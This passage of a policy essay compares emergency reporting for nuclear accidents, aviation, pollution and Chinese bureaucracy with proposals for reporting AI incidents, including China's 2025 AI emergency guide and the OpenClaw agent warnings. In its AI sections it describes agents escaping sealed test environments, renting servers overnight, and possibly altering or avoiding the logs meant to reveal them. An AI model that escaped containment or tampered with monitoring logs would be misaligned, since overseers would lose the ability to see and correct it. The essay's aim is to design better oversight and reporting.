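The entries for 3:59 and 4:36 come from the Japanese Cabinet Secretariat's *Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies*, a chapter of the government inquiry's report. TEPCO took about five minutes to send its first notification. It had a history of hiding cracks, but it probably reported this failure quickly because the law set a simple trigger, the loss of power, and because nobody could have hidden a blacked-out station after the country's largest recorded earthquake. TEPCO also needed outside help, including generator trucks. It didn't need outside help for a cracked part in a working reactor, and admitting to the crack would have meant an expensive shutdown.

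The longer delay occurred in Tokyo. Japanese law left the declaration to the prime minister, on the advice of the industry minister. The declaration came two hours and 18 minutes after TEPCO's second notification, because the prime minister, Naoto Kan, questioned officials about the legal grounds and then left for a meeting of party leaders. According to later estimates, the fuel in one reactor was already overheating when Kan signed. Under the US scheme, the plant's own staff declare the emergency without waiting for a politician.

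TEPCO had written the emergency plans that Japanese law required for each site, and the Cabinet Secretariat notes that the official guide set the planning zone at a radius of roughly eight to ten kilometres. By the evening of March 12, the government was evacuating everyone within 20 kilometres of the plant.

At least four inquiries examined the disaster, partly because their sponsors distrusted one another. Except for TEPCO's own, they mostly found the same basic problems. One of them, NAIIC (2012), was the first independent commission that Japan's parliament, the Diet, had set up. Common Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (2012) quotes its conclusion that the government, the regulators and TEPCO had "betrayed the nation's right to be safe from nuclear accidents".

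The commission traced this to years of collusion. The regulator and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut all its power, but neither had made sure the problem was fixed. The commission also found that warnings to residents were slow. When the order came to evacuate the three-kilometre zone, only about a fifth of people in the plant's host town knew about the accident.

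TEPCO was also slow to call the accident a meltdown. Its internal manual defined a meltdown as damage to more than 5% of a reactor's core, and the company had readings above that within days. It did not publicly acknowledge a meltdown until May 2011, and did not admit until 2016 that the manual had contained a definition. The threshold was observable, but nobody outside TEPCO could hold the company to it because it existed only in an internal document.

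The three accidents suggest that the public hears sooner in a more open political system, but that openness does not prevent concealment. The Soviet government kept quiet about Chernobyl for almost three days, while Japanese broadcasters were covering Fukushima within hours. Yet when there was no emergency, TEPCO falsified records for the same reasons as a Chinese mine, to keep operating and avoid blame. The first delay at Three Mile Island came from confusion, which can happen under any political system.

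### A scale for the public and a scale for action

News reports about Fukushima used a different scale, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES). It runs from 0, for a deviation with no safety significance, to 7, for a major accident. Each step represents roughly a tenfold increase in severity. INES is meant to show the public consistently how serious an event was, much as the magnitude scale does for earthquakes.

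Japan's regulator rated Fukushima at level 4 on March 12, then raised it to level 5, the same as Three Mile Island, on March 18 and to level 7, the same as Chernobyl, on April 12. The last change came after officials had estimated the total release for the whole station, most of which had occurred in March, and did not mean that the reactors had suddenly got worse. The low early ratings damaged public trust, but they did not delay the evacuation, which did not depend on them.

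An action scale, unlike a public rating, has to prompt a response before harm occurs. NRC and FEMA describe the US action levels as anticipatory, and expect an operator to declare a general emergency based on the plant's condition, before any radiation escapes. This means operators must declare some emergencies that turn out to be harmless. According to NRC and FEMA's review, none of the site area emergencies since 1980 had needed precautions such as evacuating schools. A public rating would lose credibility with that record, but the record is acceptable for an action scale.

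A government writing a plan for AI could easily confuse a public rating with a trigger. The authority should be free to revise the rating for months, but the trigger has to work in the first hours with whatever information the operator has.

### What makes a fast declaration possible

Observable triggers probably matter most. They helped even in Japan, where the operator had a poor record, and their absence helps explain the long confusion at Three Mile Island. But an operator can still misread an instrument, as with the valve light, or the instrument's range can be too small, as at Chernobyl. The US scheme therefore uses several kinds of evidence for the same barrier, including temperature, pressure, water level and radiation.

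After Three Mile Island, the NRC also stationed at least two inspectors at every plant. They do not declare emergencies, so they save little time directly, but an operator has less to gain from delay if it expects a government engineer to read the same logs. In an emergency, an automatic data link also sends readings on the core, the containment, radiation releases and the weather from the plant's computers to the NRC in nearly real time. Inspectors are not a complete solution, because Japan also had them at Fukushima and they left the site early on March 12.

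Each US plant must exercise its emergency plan every two years with the state and local authorities that would have to respond. Over eight years, the scenarios must include an armed attack, an event with little or no radioactive release, and a rapid escalation to one of the top two emergency classes. Scenarios must not be so predictable that staff can prepare their answers, and plants must correct any weaknesses an exercise reveals. Japan also held regular drills, but the Diet's commission criticised them for leaving out severe accidents.

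It is hard to say how well this would work in a disaster. *Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Plants*, published by the US industry's trade association, NEI, reports that no plant has had a general emergency since the scheme began. Operators have declared the lower emergency classes in real events, but the evidence for the highest class comes from exercises, in which nobody risks a career or a shutdown by declaring an emergency.

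### Whether AI has comparable readings

There is a good case that the nuclear approach also works for AI agents. An agent acts through software, which can log every command, and many breaches are as observable as a loss of power. Examples include a connection from a sealed test environment to the internet, the use of a password that nobody gave the agent, or a form sent to an outside website. Detecting the internet connection would have revealed the fault in Anthropic's security tests before any model reached another organisation's systems. A developer could also send such signals to a regulator automatically, as nuclear plants do.

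The proposal in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* draws directly on the nuclear rules on near misses. In 2024, for example, a US plant reported that a backup containment structure had been out of action for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the core would melt. Under the proposal, an AI company would write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model, a structured argument, backed by tests, that the model does not pose an unacceptable danger, such as helping amateurs attack a power grid. The company would then have 24 hours to report any event that weakened a claim in the case.

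This is clearer than asking staff whether an event "could plausibly" cause serious harm, but it is less definite than a nuclear action level. Two engineers reading the same radiation monitor can get the same number, but two reviewers could disagree about whether a conversation with a suspicious user weakens a claim. The proposal does not specify how much evidence would be enough. It acknowledges that companies would have a reason to make as few claims as possible, and suggests that the government review each case before release.

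The more fundamental objection is that AI has no equivalent of reactor physics. Entergy can convert a radiation reading into a percentage of damaged fuel, but nobody can calculate how many unauthorised actions mean that a developer is losing control of a model. Reactors also change slowly, so a threshold stays valid for years, while a new AI model may make last year's threshold useless. An agent, unlike a reactor, might alter or avoid the logs meant to reveal its behaviour. And in many cases of misuse, the harm happens outside the developer's systems, where its monitoring would not detect it.

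These objections are strongest for misuse and for capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability that developers test for. They are weaker for control incidents, where the question is whether an agent crossed a limit its operator had set. For those, a plan could copy the nuclear practice of counting how many barriers have failed. An agent's barriers might be its restricted permissions, the sealed network around it and the monitor that can stop it. If one failed, the plan would require an alert, and if two failed, it would require a higher level, whether or not anyone had been harmed.

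The nuclear rule on planned work would help limit the number of alarms. At Arkansas Nuclear One, staff do not have to declare an emergency over a reading they expected from scheduled maintenance, provided that the work goes as planned and the plant stays within its licence. Similarly, a developer could test whether an agent tries to escape from a sealed environment and not have to declare an emergency at each attempt. The exemption would end as soon as the agent got out. If the logs failed during the test, the developer would have to treat the monitoring barrier as threatened until it could show otherwise.

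## Why bad news is held back, and which remedies have worked

TEPCO quickly reported the blackout at Fukushima but for a long time said nothing about cracked reactor parts. Both decisions make sense if a first reporter weighs what it would lose by speaking against what it risks by keeping quiet.

### When hiding an incident pays

Let *B* be the cost of disclosing an incident, including fines, lost customers, a shutdown and blame. Let *p* be the chance that a hidden incident comes out anyway, and *F* everything the first reporter then loses, including the costs it had hoped to avoid. A first reporter that cares only about its own losses will conceal the incident when

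*B* > *p* × *F*

The 43% threshold for the Babao coal mine follows from this formula, with *B* at 1.5 million yuan and *F* at 3.5 million.

Suppose an AI developer's agent has broken into a customer's system. Disclosure would cost the company $10 million in lost contracts. If it says nothing, it has a 20% chance of being found out and losing $60 million. Silence costs $12 million on average, so the company reports. The government then introduces a $5 million fine for every such break-in.

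| Rule | *B*, $ million | *F*, $ million | *p* × *F*, $ million | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine for the break-in | 10 | 60 | 12 | Report |
| $5 million fine for every break-in | 15 | 65 | 13 | Conceal |
| Same fine, waived for a prompt report | 10 | 65 | 13 | Report |

The fine adds $5 million to the cost of reporting but only $1 million to the average cost of silence, because a company that hides the break-in is fined one time in five. Any penalty for the incident itself makes silence more attractive unless discovery is certain. Dropping such penalties would give companies less reason to prevent break-ins, but the government can waive the fine for companies that report promptly, or raise the chance of discovery above about 23%.

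Delay raises *B*, because a company that has hidden a break-in for a week must admit both the break-in and the delay. If a rule punishes a late voluntary report as harshly as an exposed lie, the company has no reason to come forward.

The formula also treats a company as one person. A manager who reports may lose a bonus this month, while the fine for concealment falls on the company years later, when the manager may work elsewhere. For that manager *F* is small, even if the fine set by law is large.

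Larger penalties for concealment have limits too, especially for near misses. With no victim to complain, the chance of discovery might be 1%. If a report would cost $200,000 in staff time and embarrassment, the penalty for hiding the near miss would have to exceed $20 million to deter concealment. Few courts would impose that for an event that harmed nobody. Raising the chance of discovery or lowering the cost of reporting is usually more practical.

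### Silence without bad faith

A first reporter may also stay silent because it does not understand what it is seeing, like the operators at Three Mile Island and, for a week or two, many officials in Wuhan. An engineer who sees an odd log entry may think there is a one in ten chance that it records a breach. Reporting it takes time and would be unnecessary nine times out of ten. Waiting a day for more evidence seems reasonable, and may still seem reasonable the next day.

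Some companies delay reporting in good faith while they investigate, so a company caught withholding bad news can claim that it was doing the same, and outsiders will struggle to prove otherwise. Fixed reporting triggers help with both kinds of delay, because they do not require engineers to be sure before they report.

The other innocent cause is filtering. Suppose doubtful reports have to pass through four levels, which in an AI company might be a team leader, the safety staff, the lawyers and the chief executive. If each level passes on 80% of what it receives, only 41% of the reports get through all four (0.8⁴), even though nobody means to hide anything. The people at each level should have to justify the reports they stop, but removing every filter is not a solution, as China's laboratories discovered during the 2013 bird flu outbreak.

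### Readings that local officials cannot change

China's central government relied on local officials to report air pollution and suspected some of them of tampering with the figures. It therefore automated the monitors in a programme dating from 2014 (American Economic Association, *Automating air pollution monitoring*, 2022). Greenstone, He and colleagues used the change to estimate how much pollution the earlier reports had left out (*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, 2022).

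Researchers found the exact day on which each of 123 cities automated its monitoring, and compared readings from 654 stations just before and after it. Switching equipment should not suddenly change the air, so a jump on that day suggests that the reporting changed. Reported levels of PM10, a measure of fine particles in the air, immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher.

Some of the jump could come from the new instruments, which may read higher than the old ones. But in that case readings should have risen nearly everywhere, and the estimated change was positive in only a little over 70% of the cities. It was statistically significant in 33. Tampering was evidently widespread, though the data are not strong enough to establish it in most individual cities.

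Once the monitors were automatic, people searched online more often for face masks and air filters, which suggests that the false readings had led them to protect themselves too little. Similarly, a company that uses an AI agent cannot take precautions against a fault that the developer has kept secret.

The nearest equivalent for AI is a log of everything an agent does, which the developer must keep and cannot edit, with a copy held outside the company. This would raise *p*, since an investigator could check the developer's account months later. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a review of reporting in nine US industries, warn that firms sometimes keep fewer records when they fear that a court will see them. AI companies may do the same unless they are required to keep the logs.

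Logs are harder to use than air monitors. Any official can compare a PM10 reading with a limit, but somebody has to interpret a log, and the developer decides what the system records. An operator can also switch a monitor off when it suits them, and *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* presents evidence that this happens with pollution monitors. A gap in an agent's log should therefore itself be a reportable event.

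Nobody yet knows whether compulsory logs would reveal many incidents that developers do not already report. A government could find out by copying the Chinese study's design and introducing outside logging at different developers on different dates. A jump in reported incidents just after each date would suggest how much had gone unreported.

### Channels around the hierarchy

Instruments can't detect many failures, such as an official taking bribes, so the centre needs people who will report them directly. *Bypass the Lying Mouths* (Gao, 2016) describes how China's leaders try to get raw information without going through the lower officials who have reasons to distort it. Their methods include surprise visits and mobile apps on which citizens can report corruption to Beijing. Gao argues that these methods have improved the leadership's knowledge of local affairs, although they work poorly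 for some kinds of data.

Emails leaked in 2014 show what happened to complaints that went through the hierarchy in one Chinese prefecture, the level of government between county and province. Pan and Chen (2018) analysed the emails, which came from the prefecture's propaganda department, in *Concealing Corruption*. The department collected complaints that citizens had posted online. Between January and November 2014 it identified 1,412 distinct complaints and sent 590 of them up to the province. The rest circulated only within the prefecture.

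| Whom the complaint accused of wrongdoing | Complaints | Sent to the province | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prefecture government | 78 | 17 | 22% |
| Counties where prefecture leaders were born or had worked | 187 | 71 | 38% |
| Other counties | 136 | 68 | 50% |

Because the department might have had innocent reasons for its choices, Pan and Chen controlled for how common an issue was, how many people it affected, whether the writer had direct experience of it, whether the province would hear of it anyway and whether it was the province's job to act. Complaints that accused the prefecture were still about 21 percentage points less likely to be passed up to the province. Gentler complaints were more likely to be passed up than angry ones, as were complaints about a single household compared with those about a whole group.

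The department sent regular, truthful reports that left out the worst parts, which made punishment unlikely. Its head's career depended on the prefecture's leaders, whom the department was supposed to monitor, and not on the provincial propaganda office. Even when the leaders had no obvious stake, half the complaints went no further (last row of the table), so ordinary filtering probably stopped more reports than self-protection did.

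The evidence comes from one prefecture, and nobody knows who leaked the emails or what officials told the province by telephone. But the prefecture does not look unusual. Pan and Chen checked 54 others, chosen at random, and the leaders of 45 had much the same career incentives.

The province could also have read most of these complaints itself, since about 84% were on websites that the prefecture had no power to censor. Prefecture officials still left complaints out of their reports, presumably because nobody above them was checking. A channel that bypasses the hierarchy works only if someone reads the messages and acts on them, which TEPCO's regulator was slow to do.

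Outside evaluators and whistleblower channels could do this for AI. An evaluator can test a model without relying on the developer's account of it, and an employee can write to the authority without going through managers and lawyers. But an evaluator whom the developer chooses, pays and can replace is in much the same position as the head of that propaganda department. Its report may be accurate and still omit what the developer would not let it see. One precaution would be to require evaluators to publish a list of what they asked for and did not get. Several AI laws now include whistleblower clauses, but there is little evidence so far on whether employees trust them or how quickly an authority would respond.

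### Targets for speed

Fines and tip lines do little about honest delay. Public health has tried to reduce it with the 7-1-7 target for outbreaks. Officials met the whole target in 27% of the events that Bochner and colleagues studied, and in 43% of those in a later study of Liberia.

These figures are more useful for locating delays than for judging the target. Liberian health workers already notified the authorities promptly, so a stricter rule on that step would have gained almost nothing. Money for laboratories or investigators would have done more good. The figures do not show that the target made anyone faster, because the studies did not compare places that used it with places that did not.

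A target of this kind depends on honest dates. The notification clock starts at discovery, and the first reporter usually decides when discovery happened. If a government tied careers to the result, as China did with its death ceilings, officials would have reason to record discovery dates a few days late. It is safer to use the target to find weak points than to judge people's performance.

An AI version would need much shorter limits, because an incident involving an agent can develop in an hour, while an epidemic takes weeks. One advantage is that logs can show exactly when an incident began and when a monitor first flagged it. The false tip to the Philadelphia police would have missed even the generous public health limits for detection and notification. Nobody can tell whether that was typical until developers publish all three intervals for many incidents, including routine ones.

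### Protection for people who report

US aviation has gone furthest in lowering *B*. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others have been able to report mistakes and hazards to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the industry, asked NASA to run it. According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article by the aircraft owners' and pilots' association AOPA, the FAA recognised that people would not trust a scheme run by the body that punishes them.

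NASA's analysts remove identifying details before a report enters the public database. The FAA may not use the reports to discipline anyone, unless they concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it will normally waive the fine or suspension for a pilot who broke the rule unintentionally, has had no recent violations and filed a report within ten days.

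In the model, the waiver makes *B* negative for many small mistakes. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude, for example, is better off filing a report than hoping nobody noticed. The immunity is too limited to protect a reckless pilot.

ASRS receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total, according to *CALLBACK*, its NASA newsletter. Wei and Heim credit the system with revealing hazards that no other source had detected. None of this measures how many accidents it has prevented.

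The number of reports is also a poor guide to how often things go wrong. NASA does not verify the reports, according to its page *ASRS Database Online*, and several people may describe the same event. In a related scheme for charter flights, the Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* counted 2,079 reports of 1,458 events. Both totals had fallen. The foundation found this encouraging but planned to check that the cause was not "Reporting Fatigue". Its *ACSF ASAP MID YEAR SAFETY REVIEW* (2026) concludes that such data can show where risk is concentrated but cannot yet measure how much the risk has changed.

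Estimating a rate requires knowing how many events went unreported and how many flights there were. This is sometimes possible. Wei and Heim, for example, cite an estimate that the FAA's channels capture 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife.

The railways show that legal protection alone is not enough. The Federal Railroad Administration copied ASRS and had NASA run its version too, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. The FAA had involved the aviation industry early in designing ASRS, which may explain why ASRS worked better.

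An AI equivalent would let engineers send near-miss reports to a body that has no power to punish their employer. If AI resembles medicine, there would be many near misses to report. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm.

But Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would take part as airlines did. The companies compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details. The industry also has almost no unions, whereas aviation unions help run some of the FAA's other schemes. Confidentiality would also be harder to protect. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among many thousands, but a useful report about an unreleased model might identify its developer to anyone in the field.

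### Mandatory or voluntary, and who receives the report

Wei and Heim's nine industries are nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Their most useful finding is that a reporting system rarely both helps people learn from mistakes and holds companies responsible for them, because people describe their mistakes more fully when they don't expect the penalties that accountability requires.

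Industries therefore tend to run separate systems. Companies usually have to report severe harm to a regulator, which can investigate and impose penalties. Mandates produce reports that companies might not otherwise send. By one estimate, legally required reports from manufacturers make up 90% of those in MedWatch, the main US database on harm from drugs and medical devices.

A mandate may also change behaviour before anything goes wrong. Wei and Heim cite research by Kesari, who found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by about 10%. This may be because companies took more care once they knew the authorities would learn of a breach.

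Vague wording can undo much of this. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there kept quiet even when the thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed the loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by about 13%. Car manufacturers took advantage of similar vagueness in the rules on safety defects. One denied that a problem was related to safety, then recalled cars because of it.

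Voluntary reporting to a body that is not a regulator generally suits near misses. People have less to fear from such a body, and it has less reason to avoid bad news. Regulators sometimes prefer not to invite reports that would make their own supervision look poor, a temptation that China's mine inspectors have faced.

Whether reporters should have to give their names depends on who they are. Companies that report under a mandate normally have to identify themselves. Individuals often fear reprisals, and some remain afraid even when the system is anonymous. But anonymous reports are harder to check because nobody can ask the reporter a follow-up question. As a compromise, ASRS lets NASA know who sent a report but hides the name from readers of its database. Legal protection probably also encourages reporting. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents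 if lawyers could not obtain the reports for a lawsuit, though they might act differently after a real mistake.

A country that used both kinds of system for AI would have to choose between many specialised channels and one general one. Twenty-two US federal agencies have at least 45 separate requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents, some of which duplicate each other. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center is a simpler model, which takes reports of chemical spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea through a single contact point and passes each one to the right agency.

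For the most serious AI incidents, Wei and Heim suggest reporting in stages, with a short notice soon after discovery and the details later. This would help an honest developer that does not yet understand what has happened. It would also make a long silence harder to excuse, since the first notice would not require a finished investigation.

The boundary between the two systems would still be a problem. Aviation can exclude accidents from its protected channel because everyone recognises a crash. But an AI agent that leaves its test environment and affects nothing important could count as either a control incident or a near miss. A developer allowed to choose the label will prefer the one that carries immunity.

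## How China has extended its emergency plans to AI

Chinese AI companies are also the first to judge how serious an incident is, and their judgement determines how quickly they must report it. Since September 2025 they have had a voluntary guide that sorts AI incidents into four grades, like those used for floods and mine explosions. The binding reporting deadlines come from rules on cyberattacks and data leaks, which apply to an AI incident only if it damages networks, systems or data.

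### Instructions from Beijing, and what binds companies

The 2025 national emergency plan mentions AI only once, in a list alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In their study of AI preparedness, Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes, but one entry is thin evidence for that.

At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for systems of "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" for AI. In a white paper on national security that May, the State Council promised "tiered management" and a rapid response for technologies such as AI. Neither statement imposed a binding duty on companies.

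The main binding rules on AI itself are the Interim Measures of 2023. They require companies to register public services that could sway opinion, such as chatbots, and to pass a security assessment before release. Regulators had a face-swapping app removed from app stores because its operator had skipped the assessment, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2025). In October 2025 the legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, but according to *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the social enterprise Concordia AI, the article creates no new obligations for developers.

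Most of the detail on AI emergencies comes from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. Its *网络安全标准实践指南——人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a draft guide on using AI safely, belongs to a series that the preface describes as technical documents offering practical guidance. TC260 also writes formal standards. One from April 2025 lists 31 risks for which providers should test their models, but it is only recommended. In *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a translation with a short introduction, CSET doubts how far anyone can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely.

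### The guide for generative AI services

TC260 published a draft of its emergency guide in December 2024, four months before the Politburo session, and allowed less than two weeks for comments. It adopted the final version on September 15, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*, and released it a week later.

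The guide has ten categories of incident. They come from a 2023 national standard on cyber incidents, as LexisNexis China's *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025) explains, so TC260 did not design them around the ways in which AI fails. Summaries of the guide concentrate on three of them:

- content incidents, in which a service produces illegal or harmful material;
- data incidents, such as leaks and the poisoning of training data;
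- cyberattacks, such as tampering with a model or overloading a service.

A chatbot that teaches someone to hack counts as a content incident.

According to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025), a provider grades an incident by the business loss, the harm to society, and the importance of the affected service and data. Level 1 is the most severe and includes large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security. A mass leak of sensitive personal data would be Level 2. Providers should report incidents at Levels 1 to 3 immediately and Level 4 incidents through routine channels.

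The guide divides a provider's work into four phases:

1. Preparation. The provider writes plans for each type and level of incident, sets up a response team, trains staff and runs drills. It also keeps libraries of keywords and test questions.
2. Monitoring and early warning. It watches the model's inputs, outputs and parameters in real time, along with network traffic, and sets automatic alerts.
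3. Response. It grades the incident, activates the matching plan, investigates, and contains the damage, for instance by suspending the service or retraining the model. It reports to the regulator and tests the service before restoring it.
4. Review. It audits what happened and updates its plans and training.

These are close to the four phases of the general emergency law, except that the guide leaves "prevention" out of the name of the first phase, which the law calls "prevention and preparedness".

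### Grading a wrong dose

Werner (2024) reports in *China's New AI Safety Guide Targets Emergency Response for Generative AI* that the draft guide included a case in which an AI system gave misleading medical information. Suppose an update causes a popular health chatbot to recommend twice the safe dose of a children's fever medicine. Over a weekend, 40,000 parents see the answer, and three children go to hospital.

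This is a content incident. The service is popular, but no hospital depends on it. The business loss is small, because the company only has to suspend the chatbot for a day. The harm to society is real but far less severe than in the examples for the top two levels. Level 3 seems the best fit, so the company should report immediately. It could also argue for Level 4, since nobody died and it lost little money. All three criteria require judgement, and the company is the first to apply them.

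Chinese regulators have proposed numerical thresholds for the spread of harmful content on hacked websites and platforms. The draft *网络安全事件分级指南*, a 2023 guide to grading cyber incidents, puts an incident in the top grade if illegal or harmful material that hackers plant on an important platform stays on the home page for six hours, is shared more than 100,000 times, or gets a million views. The final figures may differ. Similar thresholds for AI answers would be crude, because a wrong drug dose can do more damage in 100 views than a rude joke in a million, but they would make it harder for the AI company to dispute an incident's grade.

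The guide is harder to apply to the hypothetical agent that rented servers during an overnight test. The incident involved no public service, hardly any business loss and no visible harm to society. That suggests Level 4, if the guide applies at all to a system still in testing. *AI Safety in China* notes that the guide does not mention loss of control.

### Older rules with numbers and deadlines

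The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had already set much firmer thresholds in its plan for data incidents, *工业和信息化领域数据安全事件应急预案（试行）* (2024), which took effect on a trial basis in November 2024. An incident falls into a grade if it meets any one of several tests, including the three in this table.

| Grade | Direct loss, yuan | People whose data is affected | People whose sensitive data is affected | Who directs the response |
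|---|---|---|---|---|
| Especially serious | 1 billion or more | 100 million or more | 10 million or more | Ministry, with its leaders' approval or on a national decision |
| Serious | 100 million to under 1 billion | 10 million to under 100 million | 1 million to under 10 million | Ministry |
| Relatively serious | 50 million to under 100 million | 1 million to under 10 million | 100,000 to under 1 million | Local industry regulator |
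| Common | Under 50 million | Under 1 million | Under 100,000 | The company |

The company knows of the incident first and grades it. If the incident is relatively serious or worse, the company must tell the local regulator "immediately", though it has no deadline in minutes. If the local regulator considers the incident serious or especially serious, it has 10 minutes to telephone the ministry and 30 to report in writing. The ministry's data-security office then has 20 minutes to telephone the ministry's leaders and 40 to write to them.

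The thresholds create a temptation to undercount, as death-toll thresholds do in mining. A company whose AI assistant exposes the medical records of 105,000 patients must report the incident at once, but if the company counts only 95,000, it is allowed to keep the incident to itself, run the response and decide when it is over.

Two other features work better. A company must report when it thinks a relatively serious incident may be about to happen, which covers some near misses. The reporting form also lets the company write "not yet clear" for the systems and people affected, so it has less excuse to delay its report until it has a full count.

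The rules for cyber incidents, which the Cyberspace Administration issued in September 2025 and which took effect on November 1, go further. *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules* (Woo and Chen, 2026) describes reporting as mandatory for incidents above set thresholds. *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, an English translation from China Law Library, gives the deadlines, which apply to the top three grades. Critical infrastructure operators, such as those that run power grids, have one hour to tell the regulator and the police. Bodies under the central government have two hours. Other network operators, probably including most AI companies, have four hours to tell the province's cyberspace office, which then has one hour to tell Beijing.

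A company that does not yet know the cause can first report what happened, where and when, and has 24 hours to add the rest. A full analysis is due within 30 days of the end of the incident. Wei and Heim suggest this staged reporting for the most serious AI incidents.

The definition of a cyber incident is broad enough to include some AI failures. It covers harm to networks, systems or data that affects the country, society or the economy, whether the cause is an attack, a human error or a software flaw. If an AI agent wiped a hospital's patient records, that would probably qualify. The chatbot's wrong dosage advice would not, even though it put children in hospital, because it damaged no system or data.

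One event may also receive different grades under different plans. A data theft that cost 500 million yuan would be "serious" under the industry ministry's plan but "especially serious" under the 2023 draft for cyber incidents, which set the threshold for its top grade at 100 million yuan. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, a separate guidance document, has a five-level risk scale, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The scale grades AI risks rather than incidents, based on how people use a system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is.

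### Safeguards agreed in advance

Zhang and colleagues want to use frontier safety policies in the first two phases of the emergency system. In these policies, a developer names dangerous abilities a future model might have, sets a threshold for each, and commits in advance to safeguards if a model crosses it. They compare these policies to fire-resistant building codes, which prevent fires, and most emergency plans to fire escapes.

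For example, a developer concerned that a model could help an amateur write a complete cyberattack chooses a test for this ability and decides what score would be dangerous. It also decides what it will do at that score, such as guarding the model's weights more closely or limiting who can use it. These decisions belong to prevention and preparedness. The developer then repeats the test at set intervals, which belongs to monitoring and early warning. Zhang and colleagues liken this to the way China's earthquake agency watches for tremors. When a model reaches the score, the developer applies the safeguards it has already chosen instead of having to invent them in a crisis.

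The proposal would mostly build on existing requirements. Under TC260's standard of April 2025, a provider should keep documents on its training data and monitoring plans, and its model should pass tests on the 31 risks. Zhang and colleagues would add a safety policy and tests for catastrophic risks. Regulators could then make both a condition of registration. A February 2024 draft offers some precedent, as it mentioned AI that copies itself, writes malware or helps to make biological or chemical weapons.

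Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that tests can catch only dangers somebody has thought of, and that companies may test badly or break their promises. They also acknowledge that safety policies do little for the last two phases, response and recovery. For response, they suggest that developers suspend access to a dangerous model and that data centres cut off its computing power. For recovery, they suggest reviews that look for causes without blaming staff.

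Voluntary promises have a poor record. Three Chinese companies promised at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, but Zhang and colleagues found that none had done so. They also cite a Concordia AI survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. In February 2026 Anthropic, a US company, also dropped its commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues conclude that governments should write such requirements into law.

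A law could require every developer to have a policy, but it could not ensure that developers report their test scores honestly. A developer whose model scores just below a threshold that would delay its release is in much the same position as a mine with nine deaths. Outside testing would help, and China has shown that it can organise it on a large scale. In September 2025 the national cyber emergency team, CNCERT, announced the results of a test in which 559 friendly hackers examined 15 AI products from ten companies. They found 281 vulnerabilities, including 177 specific to large AI models. These were ordinary security flaws, and testing for dangerous abilities would require different experts, but the findings did not depend on the developers' own reports.

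Open models make the prevention phase even more important. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights and cannot suspend access once other people have downloaded them, so their last reliable chance to apply safeguards is before release.

### OpenClaw

OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026. It runs continuously, makes its own decisions and can operate other software.

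In February the industry ministry's vulnerability database warned that misleading instructions, faulty settings or a hostile takeover could lead the agent to act without permission. In March CNCERT warned that the agent could misunderstand its user and delete emails or a company's core data. Central regulators restricted its use at government agencies and state-owned firms. An industry alliance advised organisations to monitor agents in real time and shut them down if they behaved abnormally.

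Zhang and colleagues see parallels with the emergency system, and the response worked fairly well as early warning because the authorities acted on what the agent might do, before any catastrophe. But they used ordinary security notices and workplace restrictions. Zhang and colleagues mention no colour-coded warning, response level or single authority in command, so the episode provides little evidence about whether the tiers would work for AI.

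It was also an easy case, because the warnings did not depend on a Chinese developer reporting its own failure. Anyone could download OpenClaw, so there was often no service provider of the kind TC260's guide addresses. If the agent had deleted a county government's files, the employee who installed it might have been the first to report the incident.

TC260 has also published a 90-page report on AI agents, summarised in AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The report lists 11 threats, mostly everyday ones such as data leaks and unauthorised tool use, but it also covers limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

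### Content control and the incentive to report

The rules China has written specifically for AI mainly concern content control. Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025) describes even the emergency guide this way in its headline, and the keyword libraries and the Level 1 example support this reading. According to CSET, an earlier draft of the standard on AI services was mainly meant to stop AI from producing material the Communist Party finds objectionable. The binding deadlines, however, concern damage to networks and data, and would apply equally to a power cut and a political scandal.

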